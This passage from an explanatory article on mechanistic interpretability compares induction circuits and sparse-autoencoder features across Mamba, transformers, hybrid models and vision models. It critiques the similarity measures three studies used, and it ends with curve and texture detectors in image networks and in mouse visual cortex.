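Like a transformer, Mamba links B to the A before it and uses a later A to look up B. But it uses a convolution instead of a previous-token head, and its state instead of stored keys and values. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues let transformer heads mix each key with the one before it, and single-layer models could then learn from context. Mamba's built-in convolution provides a similar shortcut.

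The model writes the pair into the state one position late, at the token after B, although the convolution could already combine A and B at B. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" motif and saw signs of it in the name task too, but they don't know what it is for. They judged the similarity of the two induction circuits only by eye.

### Three measurements of shared features

Wang and colleagues measured how similar the features were in Mamba and Pythia-160M, two models with the same training text and tokenizer. They trained sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. The same search in a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed, gave 0.76. Training a second set of autoencoders on the original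 Pythia gave 0.81, so the method finds somewhat different features even when repeated on the same model. MLP neurons showed almost no similarity between the architectures.

By this measure, changing the architecture reduces feature similarity hardly more than changing the seed does. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, because it has twice as many layers and so had about 590,000 candidate features, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia. The features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, such as a feature for one particular token. Any network that reads the same text has access to that information, so finding it in both is weak evidence that they process text similarly. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

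Mohan and colleagues report much less encouraging figures: 0.78 for activation similarity, 0.23 for functional similarity, and only 5 per cent of features transferable between Mamba and a transformer. The figures appear in a short appendix passage that does not define the measures. Their transformer was GPT-2 small, which was trained on different text from Mamba, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and data. Their autoencoder also compressed each layer's 768 numbers into 230, while Wang and colleagues' expanded them into 24,576, so "feature" means quite different things in the two studies.

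At the other extreme, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align with features in Pythia-70M. They recorded only whether each feature was active on each of 10 million tokens. They then scored each pair of Mamba and Pythia features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They called a Mamba feature aligned if its best score with any Pythia feature was above 0.35.

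All 12,288 best scores fell between 0.23 and 0.41, so even the best pair was active together on only 41 per cent of the tokens on which either was active. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing the scores and had no estimate of what chance would produce. Chance alone could produce scores in this range. If two unrelated features are each active on half of all tokens, their expected score is $0.25/0.75 \approx 0.33$. A Pythia feature that was always active would score 0.4 with every Mamba feature that was active on 40 per cent of tokens. Without knowing how often the features were active, one can't tell whether these scores show any alignment. Pythia's dictionary was also larger, with 32,768 features, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match.

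The choice between correlation and overlap can by itself reverse a result. Suppose two features both have strength 10 on the same ten tokens, and each also has strength 0.1 on 20 tokens where the other is inactive. Over a long text, their correlation is almost 1, because the strong activity dominates. Their overlap is only $10/50 = 0.2$, because it counts weak activity as much as strong.

| | Wang and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues |
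|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M |
| Autoencoder features | 24,576 per layer in each model | 230 | 12,288 for Mamba, 32,768 for Pythia |
| What the score compares | Strength of activity | Not defined | Whether both features are active |
| Baseline | Second Pythia, 0.76 | None given | None |
| Result | 0.74 | 0.78 activation, 0.23 functional | 99.98% above 0.35 |

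The three studies may conflict less than their main results suggest. Two features can be active on the same tokens but affect the prediction differently, so two models can have features that are similar in activity but not in function. Wang and colleagues measured only activity, as did Nagaraj and colleagues. If Mohan and colleagues' functional score reflects what features do, it measures something the other two studies did not. A direct test would change matched features in both models and compare the shifts in next-token probabilities, with two Pythia seeds as the baseline. For now, Wang and colleagues' result is the most informative of the three, mainly because it has that baseline.

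### Models that mix attention and recurrence

Some recent language models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares one such hybrid, Olmo Hybrid 7B, with the transformer Olmo 3 7B. The two models' training data and recipes match closely, so this is a cleaner test of architecture than comparing Pythia with Qwen. But the paper compares only the models' predictions, not their circuits.

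The hybrid predicted most kinds of token better than the transformer did. In prose, its average advantage was 0.038 nats for content words such as nouns and 0.024 nats for function words such as prepositions. An advantage of 0.038 nats is equivalent to giving the correct token about 4 per cent more probability. The advantage almost disappeared when the next token completed a long phrase that had appeared earlier in the text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, while the transformer was better at closing an open bracket.

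Li and Merrill suggest that a hybrid's recurrent layers help track a changing situation, while its attention layers help copy earlier text and match brackets. If so, induction circuits should be mainly in the attention layers, and removing heads there should harm copying more than tracking. This division isn't inevitable, because a recurrent layer can also support copying, as Mamba's induction circuit shows.

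### Curves and textures in image models and brains

The oldest evidence that features carry over between architectures comes from image models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial image model they examined carefully. They show examples of these and of high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet. These networks differ in depth and in how their layers connect, but all four are convolutional, so the comparison doesn't test architectures built on a different basic operation.

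A vision transformer changes that operation by cutting an image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such models and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In the second layer of one model, they found curve features that each respond to a particular angle and together cover all angles. These features form the same kind of rotated family as in InceptionV1, although the transformer's design doesn't build it in.

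The transformer's early features treat position differently from those of a convolutional network. A convolutional network can detect a corner wherever it appears, but Kim and colleagues found a transformer feature that detects a corner only when the whole corner fits within one patch. They also found features for particular rows, columns and patches, which resemble the position neurons of language models.

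The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are single neurons, while those in the vision transformer are directions found by an autoencoder. In blind ratings, people found the autoencoder's features easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons in every layer, so a search limited to neurons might have missed the curve family. Kim and colleagues also list edges and low-frequency textures among the features that vision transformers share with convolutional networks. But detecting low-frequency texture is only half of what a high-low frequency detector does, so this doesn't settle whether that family carries over.

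There is some evidence for high-low frequency detection in animals. In 2023, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice whose field of view has two parts. One part responds to a texture even when its details shift, while the other responds only to a fixed pattern. The border between the parts tends to match object boundaries where fine and coarse detail meet. These neurons resemble the detectors in image models but differ slightly, because the detectors need only smoothness on one side, not a fixed pattern. The resemblance is also limited to what the neurons respond to, and a mouse's brain could produce that response with a very different circuit.
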